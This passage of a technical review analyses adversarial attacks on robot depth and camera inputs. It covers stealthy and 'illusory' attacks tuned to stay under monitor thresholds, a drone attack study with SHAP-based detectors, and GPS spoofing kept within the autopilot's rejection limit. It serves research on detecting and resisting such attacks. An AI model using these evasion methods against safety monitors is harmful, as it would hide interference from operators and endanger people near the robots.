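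| Size of the starting error | Following: χ² | Following: LSTM | Landing: χ² | Landing: LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 55% | 55% | 79% |

A smaller starting error takes longer to grow into a harmful one, so the attacker gives up speed for stealth.

The monitors did much better when the attacker altered only the images, because the other sensors still reported the true flight and so conflicted with the images. At a deviation of 0.4 m, the χ² test's detection rate was 79% in one mission and 65% in the other, and the LSTM's rates were 42% and 64%, respectively. (The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which mission is which.) Moving a vehicle across an image changes many pixels by a large amount, so the hidden attack would have a very large pixel norm.

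This suggests that an attacker who alters only a depth sensor's images faces a harder task if the monitor also uses independent motion readings. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment used colour images in simulation. It also relied on the strong assumption that the attacker has a model of the drone and live access to its sensors. Khazraei and colleagues define a hidden attack as one that no possible monitor can detect at a rate noticeably above its false-alarm rate, so a test against two monitors cannot prove that an attack is hidden.

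### Illusory attacks

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) build the statistical limit into the attack. Their attacker tries to reduce the robot's reward while keeping the KL divergence between normal and attacked runs below a threshold. They also write this threshold as ε, but it limits the difference between distributions, not the size of a change to a pixel.

Their simplest example is a task that starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise. An attacker who always reports the wrong state makes A appear two thirds of the time, which a monitor would eventually notice. If the attacker instead always lies about A but lies about B only half the time, the reported frequencies are exactly normal, although two thirds of the reports are false. They call an attack with a KL divergence of zero "perfect".

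The main tests used four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum, making a jointed figure run (HalfCheetah), and making another hop (Hopper). The monitor applied a CUSUM rule to anomaly scores from a learned model of each task and was tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of runs. In the perfect attack, the controller received readings from a simulated run that began at the mirror image of the true starting state and responded normally to the controller's commands. In the learned attack, a second network altered the readings at each step. The conventional attack, SA-MDP, had the same limit on the size of each change as the learned attack, but no limit on detectability.

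Each cell gives the share of runs with an alarm, followed by the controller's average reward:

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

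Staying hidden weakened the attack very little on CartPole but a lot on Hopper, where the controller kept about 70% of its normal reward under the perfect attack.

The perfect attack set off alarms about as often as normal operation did, as the theory requires. The learned attack on HalfCheetah set off none. That is abnormal and could reveal the attack, because the monitor would raise about 31 alarms over 1,000 normal runs. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained this attack with a simplified estimate of KL divergence and adjusted its threshold to the sensitivity of their monitor on each task. The attack's low detection rates therefore show that it evades this monitor, but another monitor might detect it more often.

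They also showed short videos of Pendulum and CartPole to ten graduate-level students who did not know the purpose of the study. After watching an introductory video of each system, the students judged whether each of 42 clips showed the same system. They marked as different 81% of the clips with the conventional SA-MDP attack, 32% of those with the learned illusory attack, and 34% of those with no attack. The students clearly noticed the SA-MDP attack, but 120 judgements of each kind of clip are too few to rule out a difference of around ten percentage points between the illusory attack and no attack. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long.

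None of these tasks involved images. The controllers received at most 17 numbers, whereas a false depth stream would have to simulate a whole scene that responds correctly to the drone's movements. That is harder to do well, and a monitor would have thousands of pixels in which to find small mistakes.

### A detector for colour and depth images

The detector in *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* checks one image at a time and needs no model of the robot's motion. The recognition system passes the colour and depth images through two networks and combines their outputs into 100 numbers. For each type of object, the designers average each of these numbers over the training images to get a point called a centroid. When the system recognises a new object, the detector measures the distance from the object's 100 numbers to the centroid of the predicted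 type and rejects the image if that distance is too large.

The designers set the threshold so that the detector rejected 10% of clean images. They then tested it with PGD attacks by an attacker who knew about the detector and tried both to avoid rejection and to cause a wrong answer. As the budget grew, the defended system lost accuracy more slowly than the undefended one, and it was more robust than a system trained on attacked images. Its accuracy still fell to zero when the budget was large enough.

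In tests, small patches on the colour image sometimes made the defended system more accurate than it was on clean images. The score counts a rejected attack as a success, and small patches often moved the 100 numbers away from every centroid. Larger patches moved them close to the centroid of a wrong type, where the detector accepted them. Over this range of sizes, larger and more visible patches were harder for the software to detect.

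The system can also miss changes in distance. It converts each depth image into colours that represent the direction each surface faces, a format the designers chose partly because it does not depend on distance. If an attack made a flat wall appear farther away without changing its angle, the converted image would hardly change. This matters little for recognising objects such as cereal boxes, but a drone relying on the depth image could hit the wall.

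The false-alarm rates in these three studies are not comparable. A rate of 10% per image may be tolerable for a robot arm that can look again, but for a camera recording 30 images per second it would mean an average of three false alarms every second. Franzmeyer and colleagues' HalfCheetah and Hopper runs lasted 300 steps, so 3% per run is equivalent to about 0.01% per step if alarms occur independently, a hundredth of the 1% per step in the drone experiment.

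### Recent checks on depth data

Recent software for checking depth streams mostly looks for natural faults. *DEPTHOR++* (2025) removes false points from time-of-flight data, such as those caused by mirrors, before another network fills in the rest of the depth image. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the confidence value that a time-of-flight camera reports for each pixel, which depends on how much infrared light returns. The robot keeps valid readings and replaces the others with distances that a network estimates from an ordinary image.

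An attacker who altered the distances but left the confidence values alone would pass this check. Comparing the measured distances with the network's estimates would help, but the robot scales those estimates to match the median of the camera's readings. If an attack made everything appear 10% farther away, the estimates would grow by 10% too.

A check inside the sensor is harder to bypass from outside. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip that marks its own laser pulses so that it can reject an attacker's. With a pedestrian 40 m away and a second laser sending false pulses, 73% of the measurements were correct with the check and none were correct without it. The experiment ran the check on recorded data, not in real time. The check also would not detect changes made after the data leaves the chip.

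Other monitors track the robot's behaviour. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines 44 rules about normal flight with a vote among five statistical models. In simulation, this method detected about 94% of anomalies, with a false-positive rate of 2.33%. The anomalies included engine failures, sensor faults and strong wind, and no attacker was trying to make them look normal.

### Whether the standard depends on the monitor

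One objection to judging detectability by monitoring software is that the same attack can be hidden on one robot and detected on another, or become detectable after a software update. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) still defines a stealthy attack by the tolerance of the installed detector, and assumes the attacker knows the detector's threshold. Under this definition, every attack on a robot with no monitor is hidden, and the perturbation budget has no upper limit.

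This dependence on the monitor helps an engineer approving one particular robot, because the result applies to the software that robot will run. It also makes attacks harder to compare across studies. A weak monitor makes any attack look stealthy, and a threshold tuned on one kind of anomaly may miss others. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) chose a threshold for a robot arm from 692 labelled camera frames, a fifth of them anomalous. The monitor detected a hand blocking the view but missed a collision between the gripper and a door handle.

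Defining stealth by KL divergence or total variation makes the limit hold for every monitor. But calculating either measure requires the full distribution of normal data, which nobody has for a depth camera in an ordinary building. Both measures also depend on which data the monitor receives. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) compares the joint angles that a robot arm reports with angles estimated from a fixed overhead camera. An attack that perfectly imitates normal joint readings has a KL divergence of zero for a monitor that receives only those readings, but a large one if the monitor also receives the camera data. The camera must also be secure, or the attacker can falsify both the readings and the images.

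Patil and colleagues add that KL may be a poor measure over the short periods that matter in a crash. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) judges monitors of robot policies by how soon they raise an alarm and how often they raise a false one. Even a prompt alarm is useful only if the robot can respond safely. For example, a drone that can no longer rely on its depth sensor needs another way to avoid the wall.

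## A drone study measured against all four standards

Hickling and colleagues say their 2022 study was the first to attack a drone steered by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error. They altered a simulated drone's depth images, counted how often it still reached its goal, and built two detectors to catch the attack. They called the smallest attack visually undetectable based on its size in pixel levels. Their results also allow at least a partial check against the other three standards.

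### The course and the policy

The drone is a quadcopter in AirSim, a flight simulator built on the Unreal game engine. In each run it must reach one of two goals, chosen at random. Both are 20 m ahead of the start and 5 m off the centre line, with obstacles in between. A run ends when the drone reaches the goal, hits something or leaves the arena. The drone can only fly forward and turn. The policy always keeps the forward speed at its maximum, so the drone avoids obstacles by steering alone, and an attack affects its flight mainly by changing the yaw rate.

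The depth images come from a simulated LiDAR and span 100 m, so the 20 m between the start and the goals fill only about 51 of the 255 pixel levels. A column 1.5 m ahead of the drone is less than four levels above zero.

The training method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses two networks. The actor outputs a speed and a yaw rate, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training adjusts the actor towards outputs with higher estimated rewards. The drone earns 5 points for reaching the goal, loses 2 for a crash, and gets smaller rewards for passing checkpoints and making progress. Training took 1,500 runs and about 24,000 time steps.

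During training, an artificial potential field corrected the actor's commands. It pulls the drone towards the goal and turns it away from nearby obstacles (those within 3 m in the printed formula, but 5 m in the text). Without the field, training took 1,750 runs. The field can also stay on in flight. On a separate validation course, the drone completed 80% of its runs without the field and 97% with it.

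### Choosing the strength of the attack

A single FGSM step at a small ε changed the policy's decisions too little, so Hickling and colleagues repeated the step, as in BIM, and tried a range of values for ε and the number of iterations. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the commanded yaw rate by 30°/s, which they also express as a 33% change. A drone that turns 30°/s too fast for one second ends up 30° off its intended heading.

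They also judged how visible three of the settings were:

| ε in pixel levels | Authors' judgement | Depth shift from one step | Largest shift after 20 steps without a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost imperceptible | 39 cm | 7.8 m |
| 2 | Shows on close inspection | 78 cm | 15.7 m |
| 5 | Noticeable | 2.0 m | 39 m |

Success rose with both settings at first, peaked at 61.1% at level 5, and then fell as ε increased further. The fall must come from a worse search rather than a more resistant policy, because an attacker with a budget of ten levels can still use any change that fits within five. Each step follows a gradient computed at the current image, which predicts the policy's response only to small changes. A step that moves every surface by 2 m or more can overshoot a change that would have worked, and the next step may undo part of it.

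For their closer tests, Hickling and colleagues used level 1 with 20 iterations, which produced a strong attack with what they considered little visual distortion.

### The effect near an obstacle

They placed the drone at five distances from an obstacle, with the goal at seven different bearings, and compared the yaw rates the policy chose with and without the attack. The differences, in degrees per second, were:

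| Bearing to goal | Obstacle at 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.5 m | 3.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 0 | 0 | 52.8 | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| −20° | 0 | 0 | 53.4 | 28.8 | 24.6 |
| −10° | 0 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| 0° | 0 | 62.1 | 53.4 | 30.6 | 24.6 |
| 10° | 0 | 62.4 | 53.1 | 32.1 | 24.9 |
| 20° | 0 | 62.7 | 53.1 | 30.9 | 25.8 |
| 30° | 0 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 32.4 | 26.4 |

Apart from the zeros, the attack's effect hardly varies with bearing, but it grows as the drone gets closer to an obstacle. Hickling and colleagues explain that the policy turns more sharply near an obstacle, so the attack has a larger turn to alter.

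Seventeen of the 35 entries reach 30°/s. Hickling and colleagues write that every non-zero case still passed their 33% threshold with only five iterations. If that threshold means 30°/s, the claim is hard to reconcile with the table, where nine non-zero entries fall short even after 20 iterations. The claim could be true if they meant 33% of the yaw rate the policy would otherwise have chosen, but then the attack would have had two definitions of success.

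The measured effect at 1 m stayed at zero at every attack strength tested. The study attributes this to the obstacle filling the image, which a small change cannot overcome. That would account for a weak effect, but an effect of exactly zero suggests that the policy's output was saturated. If the policy is already commanding its sharpest turn, a small change in the image may not affect the command at all. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. An attack on the value the network computes just before it limits the output might still work, so the zeros are weak evidence that the drone is safe at 1 m.

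### From 80% or 97% to 35%

Altering one decision does little harm because the drone corrects its course at the next step. So in the flight test, Hickling and colleagues started attacks at random moments and continued each one for five time steps. The drone completed 35% of its runs.

This result appears both as a fall from 97% to 35% and as a fall from 80% to 35%. The fall from 97% compares unattacked runs with the obstacle-avoidance aid to attacked runs without it, so 17 of the 62 percentage points come from switching the aid off. When the aid is off in both cases, the attack accounts for a fall of 45 points, from 80%. The paper's conclusion gives this as a drop of 56%, because 45 is 56% of 80.

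Hickling and colleagues do not state how many runs they flew, but with 30 in each condition, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a fall as large as 45 points. They also do not report a test with random noise of the same size. In the surgical-robot and four-legged-robot studies, such tests showed that noise alone did little harm. But an error that makes a column 1.5 m away appear 39 cm nearer or farther could disturb a drone even without an attacker, so ordinary noise of that size might have caused some of the same failures.

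### Did the total change stay within one level?

The attack is as small as the pixel-level standard suggests only if its total change stays within one level. The printed BIM formula has no clip to enforce that limit, and two other details suggest that the code had none either. Hickling and colleagues write that extra iterations distort the image less than a larger ε does, which implies that extra iterations add some distortion. With a clip, they could not raise the largest change, because a single FGSM step already moves pixels by the full ε. The fall in success above level 5 also makes sense if ε sets the length of each step.

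However, at least one printed formula does not match the code. The paper gives the reward for an ordinary step as the new distance minus the old one. If this is the distance to the goal, as the text implies, the formula rewards the drone for flying away from the goal. The trained drone flew towards the goal, so the code must have used the opposite sign. The missing clip could be a similar error in the paper.

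If the total change is capped at one level, a column at 1.5 m could appear anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9 m away. With 20 unclipped steps, it could appear 9.3 m away, too far for the drone to need to avoid it yet. A 60°/s change in the yaw rate would be an alarming overreaction by the policy to the modest error in the first case, but it could be a sensible response to the badly falsified scene in the second.

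The paper does not report the total change, which could be anywhere from one level to 20. A change of 20 levels would exceed both the common budget of 8/255 and the 16/256 that Kalra and colleagues used on robot arms.

### What a person would notice

The authors made the judgements on levels 1, 2 and 5 themselves and tested no observers. One figure shows a clean depth image beside the attacked version, which they describe as not noticeably changed. They exaggerated the perturbation itself in the figure so readers could see its structure.

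Their judgement that level 5 is noticeable roughly fits Redgrave and Czajka's study, where participants noticed more than half of the altered bird photographs at 4/255. But photographs are only a loose guide to depth images, and it is unclear whether the three judgements refer to a single step or to the result of many. If 20 steps at level 1 had moved most pixels by close to 20 levels, the change would have been easy to see, at least on smooth surfaces. The judgement that level 1 is almost imperceptible therefore suggests that either the total change was clipped or many of the steps cancelled each other out.

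A grey scale from 0 to 100 m also helps the attacker. If brighter grey means farther away, the whole course falls in the darkest fifth of the scale, where people are less sensitive to noise. An operator who set the display to 0 to 20 m would still see everything between the start and the goals, and a change of one grey level would become a change of five, close to the six at which people noticed a changed square on the panda photograph.

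So the claim of invisibility is plausible for one level on the full-range display but doubtful on a display suited to the course. A fair test would use video, because each attack lasted five time steps and a burst of speckle may be easier to notice than the same pattern in a still image.

### Comparison with the sensor's error

The attack clearly fails the sensor-error standard. Pham and colleagues quote LiDAR errors of 3 to 5 cm, so even a one-level step is about 8 to 13 times larger than an ordinary error. If the steps accumulated, the change could exceed 150 times the 5 cm error. A stereo camera would not make the attack look more natural at the distances in the steering test, because the example camera from the section on sensor error is off by less than 1 cm at 1.5 m and by 3 cm at 3 m.

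Most of this gap comes from the choice of a 100 m range. Over the 3 m range that Yan and colleagues use, one level would be within a typical LiDAR's error. A 3 m range would be too short for Hickling and colleagues' policy if it plans its route around obstacles farther ahead, but a 25 m range would cover the course and reduce one level to about 10 cm.

The study's results don't show how the policy handles errors the LiDAR could actually make. A 5 cm error is only about an eighth of a level on this scale, and the smallest perturbation tested was one level. The depth images do contain some errors, because the software fills gaps by interpolation and may create a false surface between the edge of a column and the far background. The policy's training included such errors, but they occur only in gaps in the scan, whereas FGSM can alter the whole image.

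The printed training algorithm adds noise to the drone's actions but not to its depth images. A more recent drone policy, in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains on depth images with added Gaussian noise, scaled at each pixel by the confidence of the depth reading. This makes the training images more like those from a real sensor, which is more reliable at some pixels than at others. A tester could also use the noise scale to set a perturbation budget for each pixel.

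### How the two detectors work

Hickling and colleagues built both detectors on SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributes to a model's decision. To calculate an input's SHAP value, the method compares the model's output with and without that input, for many combinations of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences. An exact calculation would be far too slow for a depth image, so they used DeepSHAP, which estimates the values layer by layer through the network.

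If a column is ahead, pixels on its right side may push the policy towards a right turn, and pixels on its left side towards a left turn. The first detector, a convolutional neural network (CNN), checks for this pattern in images made from the SHAP values of the last five time steps. In a clean image, the large values should lie along the edges of obstacles. An attack should weaken the values along those edges and give more weight to scattered pixels.

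Each pixel has one such value for forward speed and one for yaw rate, which makes more than 300,000 values at every time step. The second detector avoids most of this work by using an inner layer of the policy that summarises the depth images in 48 numbers. It computes how much each number contributes to the yaw rate and passes ten time steps of these contributions to an LSTM.

| | CNN detector | LSTM detector |
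|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,000 states | 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples |
| Accuracy on validation data | 90% | 91% |
| Accuracy on the test course | 80% | 90% |
| Time to compute SHAP values | 13.33 s | 0.019 s |
| Time to classify them | 0.162 s | 0.001 s |

A simple fully connected network reached 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The 91% accuracy given for the LSTM in the abstract is on validation data, and its test accuracy is 90%. The text gives about 21 s for the CNN's SHAP values, but the table of run times gives 13.33 s. Either would be too slow for a drone in flight. The LSTM detector and the policy together need less than 0.08 s per decision.

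### What 80% and 90% accuracy mean

The CNN's test included one clean and one attacked example for every time step, so guessing would be right half the time. If the LSTM's test had the same balance, its 90% accuracy means that its false-alarm and miss rates add up to 20%. Hickling and colleagues do not report the two rates separately. If both are 10%, the drone would average at least two false alarms in an unattacked flight as long as the one they plot, which lasts more than 24 time steps.

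An accuracy of 90% on balanced data also means that the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 80 percentage points. The total variation distance between attacked and clean data is therefore at least 0.8, so this attack is far from hidden in the statistical sense of the previous section. A person might see nothing unusual in the depth image even though the software detects most of the attacks.

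Hickling and colleagues suspect that the CNN misses attacks that hardly change the drone's decision. This fits the numbers, since a detector that caught exactly the 61% of attacks that succeed, missed all the others and never raised a false alarm would be 80.5% accurate. The LSTM must catch some of the unsuccessful attacks too, because even with no false alarms it would have to detect about half of them to reach 90%.

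The test may still overstate how well the LSTM detects attacks. The flight attacks lasted five time steps, but the detector examines ten at once. If every step in its attacked samples was altered, an attack in flight would fill at most half of the window and could be harder to recognise. The reported tests also used only one attack setting, level 1 with 20 iterations. Unlike the tests of the colour-and-depth object recogniser, they did not include an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

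Simpler checks might also detect the attack. If 20 steps accumulate without a clip, a column at 1 m could end up with a negative distance, which any range check would reject. A residual test could flag a sudden jump of 39 cm wherever the monitor can predict the scene well. The policy takes about 0.05 s to choose an action, and computing 20 gradients in a row would probably take a second or more on the same hardware. A simulator can wait for that calculation, but on a drone in flight the delay would show up in the data.

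An alarm would not have saved the drone in this study, because the drone had no way to respond to one. Hickling and colleagues leave recovering a correct decision and testing in the real world to future research.

### Studies that followed

Three later papers cite the study, but none repeats the drone experiment. Two come from the same research group and apply its LSTM detector to spacecraft, with attacks on camera images instead of depth. For camera images, ε limits changes in brightness or colour, so neither paper can confirm the results for distance.

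In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) attacked a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a camera on an approaching spacecraft. Their attack detector was 99.21% accurate in simulation and 96.29% accurate on images from a laboratory set-up. The laboratory result is the best evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but both figures are hard to compare with the drone study's 90% because the task, sensor and attack are different.

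Wang and colleagues also write that ε must be small enough for people not to see the change. Their example image uses an ε of 0.05, or about 13 pixel levels, well above the 5 that Hickling and colleagues called noticeable. A cluttered photograph might hide a larger change than a depth image does, but the difference shows that the word "invisible" is a poor guide to the size of an attack, even within one group. *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC* (Wang and Aouf, 2024) applies the same approach to a simulated Mars landing, where the lander steers by colour images of only 24 by 24 pixels. The attacker again uses FGSM.

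The third paper, *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025), is more critical and argues that attacking depth images is impractical because it requires precise changes to a very large number of pixels. This objection is strong against an attacker who must work from outside the drone, but weaker against one who has already broken into the software between the LiDAR and the policy, which is the access Hickling and colleagues assume.

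Jung and colleagues instead falsify the drone's position. Their policy, like Hickling and colleagues', combines depth images with the direction and distance to the goal, so a false position can steer the drone towards an obstacle even when every depth value is correct. They take their limit from PX4, a widely used autopilot, which compares each GPS reading with its own position estimate and rejects the reading if the difference is too large. In a simulation, they could move the estimate away from the true position by about 1 m per second without a rejection, and the error reached nearly 40 m after 35 seconds.

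Jung and colleagues then applied that limit in AirSim, with an obstacle 100 m ahead and a target 150 m away, and the drone hit the obstacle. They did not run the autopilot and the policy together, so the full attack remains untested. Hickling and colleagues' detectors would probably have difficulty detecting it, because they use only the SHAP values for the depth images and discard those for the goal's direction and distance.

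## How a faint distortion changes what the robot does

Hickling and colleagues did not compare their attack on the drone with random noise, but a short calculation shows why an attack should have a much larger effect than noise with the same ε, at least while the changes are small.

### Why many small changes add up

Take one number that the policy outputs, such as the yaw rate a. For small changes to the image, the policy behaves almost like a linear function, so the yaw rate changes by about

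Δa ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ is the gradient of the yaw rate at that pixel. As with the loss in FGSM, an attacker can make all the terms add up, so the largest possible change is

Δa(attack) = ε · Σ|gᵢ|

Random noise ignores the gradients, so most of its terms cancel. If each δᵢ takes an independent random value, spread evenly between −ε and ε, it has a standard deviation of ε/√3. The variances of independent terms add, so the yaw rate has a standard deviation of

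σ(noise) = (ε/√3) · √(Σgᵢ²)

If all n gradients have the same size g, the attack changes the yaw rate by εng, while the change caused by the noise has a standard deviation of εg√(n/3). The ratio of the attack's effect to this standard deviation is √(3n), or about 310 for the 32,768 pixels in one of the drone's depth images. If an attack on that image made the drone turn 60°/s too fast, noise with the same ε would typically change the yaw rate by 0.2°/s.

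Real gradients are unequal, which lowers the ratio. If they follow a normal distribution, it falls from about 310 to 250. If only 300 pixels along the outline of a column affect the command, all equally, the ratio falls to 30.

Correlated errors narrow the gap as well. The 8 × 8 block example from the section on monitoring software has only 512 independent errors, which gives a ratio of 39 for equal gradients. If a calibration error shifts the whole scene by ε, the command changes by ε·|Σgᵢ|, which equals the attack's effect when all the gradients have the same sign. For braking, a larger distance at almost any pixel ahead is a reason to brake less, so the error could be nearly as harmful as an attack. For steering, pixels on the left and right tend to have opposite effects, which partly cancel, so the same error could be almost harmless.

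### Where the linear estimate fails

The calculation assumes that the gradients stay constant as the image changes, which is true in a neural network only for small changes.

The formula also predicts no effect when the policy's output is already at its limit, although a larger change might still alter the command. The output may have been at its limit in the drone study's tests at 1 m. Rounding inside the network has a similar effect. *REDACT* (Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a four-legged robot that summarises each depth image in 64 numbers and rounds each number to one of five values. A small distortion has no effect if the number stays within its rounding interval, but makes the rounded value jump if it pushes the number into the next interval.

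Even an accurate estimate covers only one command. What happens to the robot depends on the commands that follow.

### From a wrong command to a collision

Suppose a drone flies at 2 m/s, receives a command every 0.1 s, and will pass a column 2 m ahead with 40 cm to spare. An attack makes it turn 60°/s too fast towards the column for one command, putting its heading off by 6°. If the next command turns it back at the same rate, the drone ends up about 2 cm off its planned path.

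If the attack affects five commands in a row, the heading error reaches 30°. The drone would be 51 cm to the side by the time it had turned back, so it would hit the column. The sideways error grows roughly with the square of the number of consecutive wrong commands, because the drone keeps moving while its heading gets worse. Five wrong commands with a recovery after each would move the drone only about 10 cm to the side. An attack that lasts several time steps, like the one in the drone study's flight test, can therefore cause crashes that isolated errors would not.

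Overestimating the distance to a wall leaves a robot less room to brake. Suppose the same drone slows down at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop, and starts braking when it measures 1.3 m or less to a wall. With correct readings, it stops 30 cm from the wall. An ε of 1/255 over a 100 m depth range can make the wall appear 39 cm farther away. If this happens only in the image taken at 1.3 m, the drone starts braking at the next image, at 1.1 m, and stops 10 cm from the wall. If it happens in every image, the drone starts braking at 0.9 m and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Over a 3 m range, the same ε moves the wall by 1.2 cm, and the drone stops in time even if the attack affects every image.

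A policy with memory can keep reacting to an altered image after the attack has stopped. The drone policy takes five successive depth images as input, so one altered image can affect five commands, although it makes up a fifth of each input.

The timing of an error can matter more than how long it lasts, especially for a robot that has to balance. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to attack a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The network is penalized each time it interferes, so it learns to wait until the robot is vulnerable. In one run it did nothing while the robot walked on flat ground, then interfered a few times just before the stairs, and the robot fell. A limit on the size of each change does not account for this timing.

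### Random noise and attacks at the same epsilon

In the surgical-robot trials, random noise eliminated at most one success in ten for each policy, while PGD eliminated all of them. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, made the same comparison with many more runs, using simulated tasks and colour images. They attacked LeWorldModel, which turns each image into an embedding of 192 numbers and predicts how a sequence of actions would change it. A planner tries many sequences and chooses the one whose predicted embedding is closest to that of a goal image.

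The attacker picks a false scene in which an object has moved, then uses PGD to alter the real image until its embedding resembles that of the false scene. They altered either the camera images during the run or the goal image before it. Success rates over 250 or 300 runs were:

| Task and altered input | No attack | Uniform noise, 8/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | False scene itself |
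|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, camera images | 86.0% | 86.4% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 48.0% | 44.8% |
| Two-Room, goal image | 86.0% | 87.2% | 43.6% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Push-T (push a block into position), goal image | 87.0% | 87.7% | 62.0% | 32.3% | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Reacher (move an arm to a pose), goal image | 61.2% | 60.4% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% |
| Cube (move a cube), goal image | 70.0% | 70.8% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% |

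Noise at ε = 8/255 made no measurable difference on any task, but an attack at ε = 2/255 reduced success on all of them. This is strong evidence that the direction of the changes, rather than their size, caused the failures.

The gap is more direct in the embeddings, which uniform noise moved by 0.06 to 0.42 units. An attack meant only to push the embedding as far as possible moved it by 6.4 units at 1/255. That is at least 15 times as far, and about 100 times if the smallest noise figure was also measured at 1/255. Both ratios are smaller than the roughly 670 that the formula √(3n) gives for an image with this many colour values. This is expected, because the formula applies to a single output with equal gradients, while noise moves all 192 numbers in the embedding at once.

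The results also show that the linear estimate stops holding as ε grows. When the attacker altered Two-Room's camera images, success levelled off by 4/255, close to the 44.8% that Bhosikar and colleagues measured when they gave the planner clean images of the false scene. Once the planner is working from the false position, a larger ε adds little. The difference between 46.4% and 48.0% could easily be due to chance.

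An attack can also mislead the planner without greatly reducing task success. On Cube, the altered image's embedding came as close to the false scene's as it did on Push-T, but success fell by only 17 percentage points. In 73% of the runs, the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start, so the planner had little to do.

LeWorldModel includes a monitor that compares each predicted embedding with the next one it receives. On Push-T, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor caught every attack that altered a single camera image, but only 44 to 59% of attacks that altered all the images consistently. Sustained errors like these also do more harm in a control loop.

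Computing the change took about 0.5 s per image, or 0.1 s with fewer steps, so a live attack on a fast robot would be difficult but possible. The attacker also needed the model's parameters and a picture of the false scene. The experiment supports the amplification argument but gives little evidence about which ε matters for depth, because here ε limits changes in colour.

### Random faults in depth images

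Three recent studies show that depth errors can stop a robot even when there is no attacker. The errors came from corruption (simulated faults or deliberate interference with the sensor) rather than a search for the most harmful change, so the results do not measure robustness to optimised attacks.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption*, tested robot-arm policies that use depth to give each part of an image a position in space. They simulated sensor faults based on measurements from a RealSense D405 and an Azure Kinect. At the strongest setting, called saturated, the disparity noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 pixel, each depth value comes from a point about half a pixel away, and half the pixels along depth edges go missing. Another 0.5% go missing at random.

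The table gives average success over 18 simulated tasks. 3D Diffuser Actor is an existing policy, and NISE is the paper's own:

| Policy | Depth images in training | Clean test | Mild faults | Saturated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor | Clean | 81.3% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | Clean and corrupted | 64.8% | 60.2% | 47.8% |
| NISE | Clean | 89.7% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| NISE | Clean and corrupted | 89.0% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

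Yang and colleagues call the steep fall in the first row a "depth-noise cliff". It is consistent with the harmless noise in the LeWorldModel study, because that noise was capped at a few levels and these faults are not. On the example stereo camera from the section on sensor error, disparity noise of 0.25 pixel moves a surface 1 m away by less than 1 cm. A missing pixel at the same distance reads zero instead of 1 m, an error of a third of full scale over a 3 m range. The missing edges may therefore cause most of the fall, but Yang and colleagues applied all the faults together, so the effect of each is unknown.

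NISE reduces the damage by learning, during training, to predict what one camera's depth image would look like from another camera's position. This teaches it to ignore errors that appear in only one camera's image. It also relies less on fine position detail where depth is uncertain. For a spatial detail of frequency ω and a position error with standard deviation σ, it starts from a weight of exp(−σ²ω²/2) and adjusts this during training. Fine detail therefore loses weight first as σ grows.

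Much of NISE's advantage over 3D Diffuser Actor comes from a stronger image network. With both methods switched off, NISE still reached 75.5% under mild faults, against 60.2% for 3D Diffuser Actor. Adding the second method to the first raised the success rate for inserting a peg from 58% to 68%, but didn't change it for pressing buttons, a task that tolerates larger errors.

Legged robots have another option because they can walk on moderate terrain without seeing it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a controller for the four-legged Unitree Go2 that stops using its depth camera when the images look unreliable and relies on its joint and body readings instead. They tested it in simulation with blocked images, large false rectangles and strong random noise, for 100 runs on each kind of terrain.

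PROOF completed 95 to 100% of its runs, depending on the terrain. A version without the switch completed 73 to 96%, and one that had not been trained to walk without depth data completed none. The tests covered only rough ground, slopes and stairs, leaving out gaps because a controller cannot prepare for a gap it cannot detect.

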